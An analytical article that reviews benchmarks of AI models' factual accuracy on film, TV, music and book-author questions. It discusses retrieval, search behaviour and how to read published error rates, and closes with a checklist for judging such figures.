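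Claude Sonnet 4 was an odd choice for a study of what leading models can do in 2026. It came out in May 2025 and scored far lower on SimpleQA Verified than Gemini 3 Pro, which had been out for four months when Gracenote compiled its lists.

Many hits of March 2026 were also too new for Claude to know about. PPC Land reports a hallucination rate of 12% for US titles from before 2025, compared with 96% for 2026 titles in South Korea. The 12% is the better guide for someone asking about older American films, but what it measures is unclear. Spain's rate was 70% even for older titles, yet no country had more than 28.3% of its titles wrong in every detail, so the two figures almost certainly use different definitions.

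It is also unclear how Gracenote counted declined answers. Claude replied that it had no reliable information about *GOAT*, a 2026 animated film. Gracenote's *Why ungrounded large language models can't fix content discovery* (2026) presents the 506 titles as cases where the model failed to admit that it didn't know, which suggests that the model made them up. The 53% is harder to interpret. If a declined answer counts as a mismatch, the other 47% includes both wrong names and declined answers. There could be many declined answers, since Haas and colleagues found that this model attempted only a third of their questions.

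The quality scores are inconclusive. In the United States, 37% of answers fell into the "zero quality" band but only 21.5% of titles were wrong in every detail, so the other answers in that band could be refusals. In Australia, though, the share of titles wrong in every detail (26.5%) was slightly higher than the share of zero-quality answers (25.5%).

The study is decent evidence that a streaming service shouldn't let a year-old model describe current hits from memory. Its figures don't measure how often models get film credits wrong. The 53% comes from 100 films, so it has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even leaving aside the other doubts.

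### The episode test

A follow-up, Gracenote's *Can AI find the right TV episode?* (2026), covers 100 popular episodes in each of the same 13 countries and reports missing answers separately. The model had no information on 604 of the 1,300 episodes (46.5%), including 31 of the 100 in the United States and 73 of the 100 in Sweden.

On average, 27% of each description was accurate for the US episodes, compared with 69% for US films and shows. If that average counts the 31 blanks as zero, the descriptions that the model did write were about 39% accurate (27 divided by 0.69, the share of episodes it described).

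The questions identified each episode only by its series, season and episode number. For season 2, episode 6 of *Stranger Things*, the model combined events from several episodes. Gracenote concedes that viewers don't search this way, although streaming services use such numbers internally. A low score on this test doesn't mean that the model would fail if given the episode's title or a description.

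### MusicSimpleQA

*MuCPT* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a music test modelled on SimpleQA. Of its 500 questions, 300 are about currently popular artists and 200 are spread evenly across levels of popularity. Most concern a singer's life and career rather than who wrote a song. Typical questions ask where the Taiwanese singer Jay Chou is from, what his first solo album was called and which talent show launched Zhou Shen's singing career.

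| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with further training on music text | 77.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from encyclopaedia entries about singers, graded all the answers and took the test itself. Its score may be too high, because a model could tend to write questions about facts it has learned well and to mark answers worded like its own as correct. The top model scored 2.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, but the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points if the two results are treated as separate samples, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

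The gain from 36.0% to 77.6% is far too large to be due to chance. Tian and colleagues got it by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 32B on 40 billion tokens of music text, mixed with general text to limit forgetting. Half of the music text came from articles on the Chinese app WeChat. They found these articles by searching for about ten million popular song names.

They don't report checking whether the training text contained the encyclopaedia entries behind the questions. If it did, the result shows that a model can learn facts from text that states them, which is useful to a company that wants a model to know its catalogue. But it is weaker evidence that the model became better at answering music questions in general.

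The choice of training text affected the score. In a smaller experiment, Tian and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven billion tokens from one source at a time. It scored 45.8% after WeChat music articles, 36.6% after music text from an open collection and 29.0% after text on film and entertainment. All these figures count only correct answers, so they don't show how often a model gave a wrong name instead of declining.

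### ArtistMus, with and without passages

A developer can give the model relevant passages along with the question instead of training it on more text. Kwon, Doh and Nam (2025) tested this in *ArtistMus* with 3.2 million passages from 144,000 music-related Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote two four-option questions about each of 500 artists from 163 countries or regions. One question was about a fact, such as the Swedish singer Robyn's vocal range, and the other required some reasoning. People checked the final set.

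In the first condition, each model answered from memory. In the second, a search program added the four passages whose words best matched the question. In the third, another program reranked the search results by relevance and chose which to include. The table gives the percentage of factual questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | From memory | With passages | With reranked passages |
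|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0 | 84.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| ChatMusician 7B | 26.8 | 32.4 | 36.4 |

Random guessing would score 25%. If Qwen3 8B picked at random whenever it lacked the answer, its score of 35% implies it had stored only about 13% of the facts, since 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.35. With reranked passages it came within four points of GPT-4o, because it no longer needed to have stored the fact. ChatMusician, a model trained specifically for music, often failed to follow the instructions and gained little.

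Gains this large are unlikely in a music app. GPT-4o wrote every question in that test from text in the database, so the database always contained the answer. On TrustMus, a set of 400 questions based on the *Grove* music dictionary, the same database and reranking raised the open models' scores by only 6 to 13 points. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 34% to 43%. The *Grove* questions may be harder, but many of their answers are probably missing from the database's Wikipedia passages.

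Kwon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 questions and answers from the same Wikipedia pages. Without passages, its factual score rose only from 39.0% to 40.8%, and its score on the reasoning questions fell by 9 points. Tian and colleagues achieved far more through training, but they used billions of tokens and 256 specialised processors. A company with a good catalogue can connect the model to it for much less money, and can correct a credit without retraining the model.

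### Naming the author of a passage

In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) took the ten most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg in March 2024, cut each into 400-word passages, and asked three open models who wrote each passage. People then checked 162 answers per book for each model, except for Ibsen's short play *A Doll's House*, where they checked all 67.

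In this task, the model has to recognise the book from its characters, events or wording, or infer the author from the style, which is different from naming the author of a given title. Llama 2 13B attributed one passage to Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, which wasn't among the ten books. This mistake doesn't show what the model would have answered if given the correct title and asked for its author. The results are relevant to identifying unlabelled extracts, but they can't be used as an error rate for ordinary questions about books.

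Adewumi and colleagues score wrong answers with what they call the Simple Hallucination Index, or SHI:

SHI = i / (c + i + u)

Here c, i and u are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unknown answers. "Unknown" includes both admissions of ignorance and empty replies. SHI is therefore the ordinary share of wrong answers under a new name. Because the three shares add up to one,

SHI = 1 − accuracy − share unknown

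| Model | Accuracy | SHI | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.724 | 0.263 | 0.013 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.421 | 0.276 | 0.303 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.375 |

Mixtral answered almost every passage, so its SHI is only 0.013 lower than one minus its accuracy, which is 0.276. Accuracy and SHI had a correlation of −0.9996 across the ten books, mostly because Mixtral so rarely declined to answer, though Adewumi and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that SHI works well. SHI is more informative for the other two models. Llama 2 was right far less often than Mixtral but gave wrong names about equally often, because it left 30% of the passages unanswered.

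Three of the ten books are by the 18th-century novelist Tobias Smollett, and they account for most of Mixtral's errors. Mixtral named the right author for 10% to 29% of the passages in those three books and for about 98% in the other seven. With so few books, one author can change the average a lot.

Smollett's *The Adventures of Ferdinand Count Fathom* also shows why downloads are a poor measure of what a model was trained on. It had 39,848 downloads that month, about twice as many as *Great Expectations*, but Adewumi and colleagues found only 6 mentions of it on Wikipedia, compared with 2,489 of Dickens's novel. Accuracy correlated with Wikipedia mentions (0.68 to 0.86) but had no clear relationship with downloads.

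### How accurate models are with search

Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search, but they give no figure. The best model in their test scored 55% from memory. The question writers had already found a web page with the answer to each question, so the result shows what search can do when a good source exists, which may not be the case for a self-published novel.

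Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, entered questions from the original SimpleQA into Google and assessed 1,609 of the resulting overviews, which Gemini 3 wrote in early 2026. Oumi used GPT-5 to compare them with the reference answers and its own model to check each claim against the passages that Google cited.

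About 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were right and had every claim supported by the cited passages. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 39% measures how often a reader could verify the whole overview from its citations. Some of the 9% marked wrong may be right answers that contradict faulty reference answers in SimpleQA. Oumi had to leave out overviews whose cited passages its program couldn't retrieve, so the sample isn't random.

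Google told reporters that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both objections are fair, and the second applies to many tests in this field. Even so, 91% is a more realistic estimate of a quick search summary's accuracy on hard questions than "near perfect".

Webb also compared Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on 158 questions. The share of all answers that were wrong fell from 11% to 6%, while the share that were right but included at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The fall is about eight questions and could be chance, but the rise is too large to be chance. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 questions.

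### The errors that remain

A search can return the wrong work. If a user asks about another work called *Trucker* and the model opens the record for the 2008 film, it will accurately report the wrong cast. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) sets out a test for this mistake. Its tasks include records that share a name, differ only in date or version, or have nearly identical descriptions. Music catalogues contain all of these, since one song may have a studio recording, a remaster, several live versions and dozens of covers. An app can reduce the risk by searching with the year or a catalogue number and displaying which work it found.

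The model can also find the right page and misread it. In an example from The Decoder, Google found a website that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then told the user that there was no record of his induction. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes this error from one in which the model relies on its own memory instead of the retrieved text. The second error could easily affect questions about who wrote a song, because the model may have learned a strong link between the song and its singer before it reads the page that names the writer.

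Sometimes the error comes from the source. Google gave 1987 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, where the reference answer is 1986, and cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted one another. Facebook was the second most common source in Oumi's test, and Reddit was the fourth. Even when several pages agree, they may not be independent. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search engines cited copied versions of articles, and lyrics sites may likewise copy a wrong credit from one another.

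Finally, the credit may be missing. A model should then decline to answer, but search can make it less likely to do so. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer or were too vague to answer. When the models could run up to ten Wikipedia searches per question, their accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which they correctly declined the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% rise and a 12.8% fall, are these same changes in relative terms.

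The models did worst on ambiguous questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state. They declined or asked for clarification 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. "Who wrote 'Home'?" is ambiguous in the same way, because many works share that title.

Six models declined to answer unanswerable questions only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant retrieved passages seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Such indications are rare, since people seldom write about what nobody knows. A page about an obscure song will usually name the performer but hardly ever mention that the songwriter is unknown, so a model may give the performer's name instead. Xie and colleagues didn't test songwriter credits, but their results suggest this error is likely.

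When the six models were told they could decline, their overall rate of correct declining rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. A music database can help even more by returning a clear message that it has no writer on file, instead of a record with an empty field.

### When a model chooses to search

Access to a search tool doesn't help if the model answers without using it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about entertainment. Half the questions were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and half were about widely known facts. Each model could answer with or without searching.

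GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose sensibly when to search, doing so on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Both got 83% of the news questions right. Mistral Small searched on just 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. It usually declined to answer the other 152, although a search could probably have found the answer. The records of when Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku searched were too unreliable to use.

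The models' success depended partly on how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, either a year or a word such as "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1, adding a point when it searched and answered correctly and usually subtracting one when it didn't search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. Some of that drop could be because the questions without a cue were harder, since the score also depends on finding the right answer.

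The instructions also differed. Most of the models were prompted to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, but GPT-5 mini never received that prompt because of a programming error. Each model answered each question only once.

An old B-side fits neither half of this test. The song isn't recent, so nothing in the question suggests a search, and its credit isn't widely known. Models that search reliably for last week's news may answer from memory when asked who wrote "Old Man" on *Forever Changes*. A user can avoid the problem by telling the chatbot to look up the credit.

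The 2022 paper that introduced PopQA proposed a rule for such cases. A program checked how popular the subject was and retrieved passages only if its popularity fell below a threshold, which was set separately for each kind of fact. Otherwise, the model answered from memory. At the time this saved money, and it also improved accuracy because irrelevant passages could mislead a model that already had the right answer.

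The rule is now mainly of historical interest, since many models decide when to search and can read longer texts. It can also fail when works share a title. A program that looks up the popularity of "Old Man" will probably find Neil Young's song, classify the subject as famous and skip the search that would have found Bryan MacLean.

### A checklist for published figures

1. **What did the questions ask for?** A test of actors or singers' birthplaces doesn't measure songwriter credits, and multiple choice is easier than producing a name.
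2. **Which works did it include?** Look for how the testers chose them, how they weighted popular and obscure ones, and how many came out after the model's training data ended.
3. **Which model was it?** The figure should come with an exact version, a date and a note of whether search and thinking were on.
4. **Where did the reference answers come from?** Be careful if the same database supplied both the model's answers and the marking, or if the publisher sells it.
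5. **What happened to declined answers?** "53% matched" doesn't mean that 47% were wrong.
6. **What is the percentage a share of?** Check the denominator, and whether a change is in percentage points or relative to the earlier figure.
7. **Who graded the answers?** A model shouldn't grade its own test without people checking a sample.
8. **Could the difference be chance?** With 100 works, a result near 50% has a margin of about 10 points.
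9. **If the model had a database, was the answer always in it?** A useful test also includes missing credits and works that share a title.
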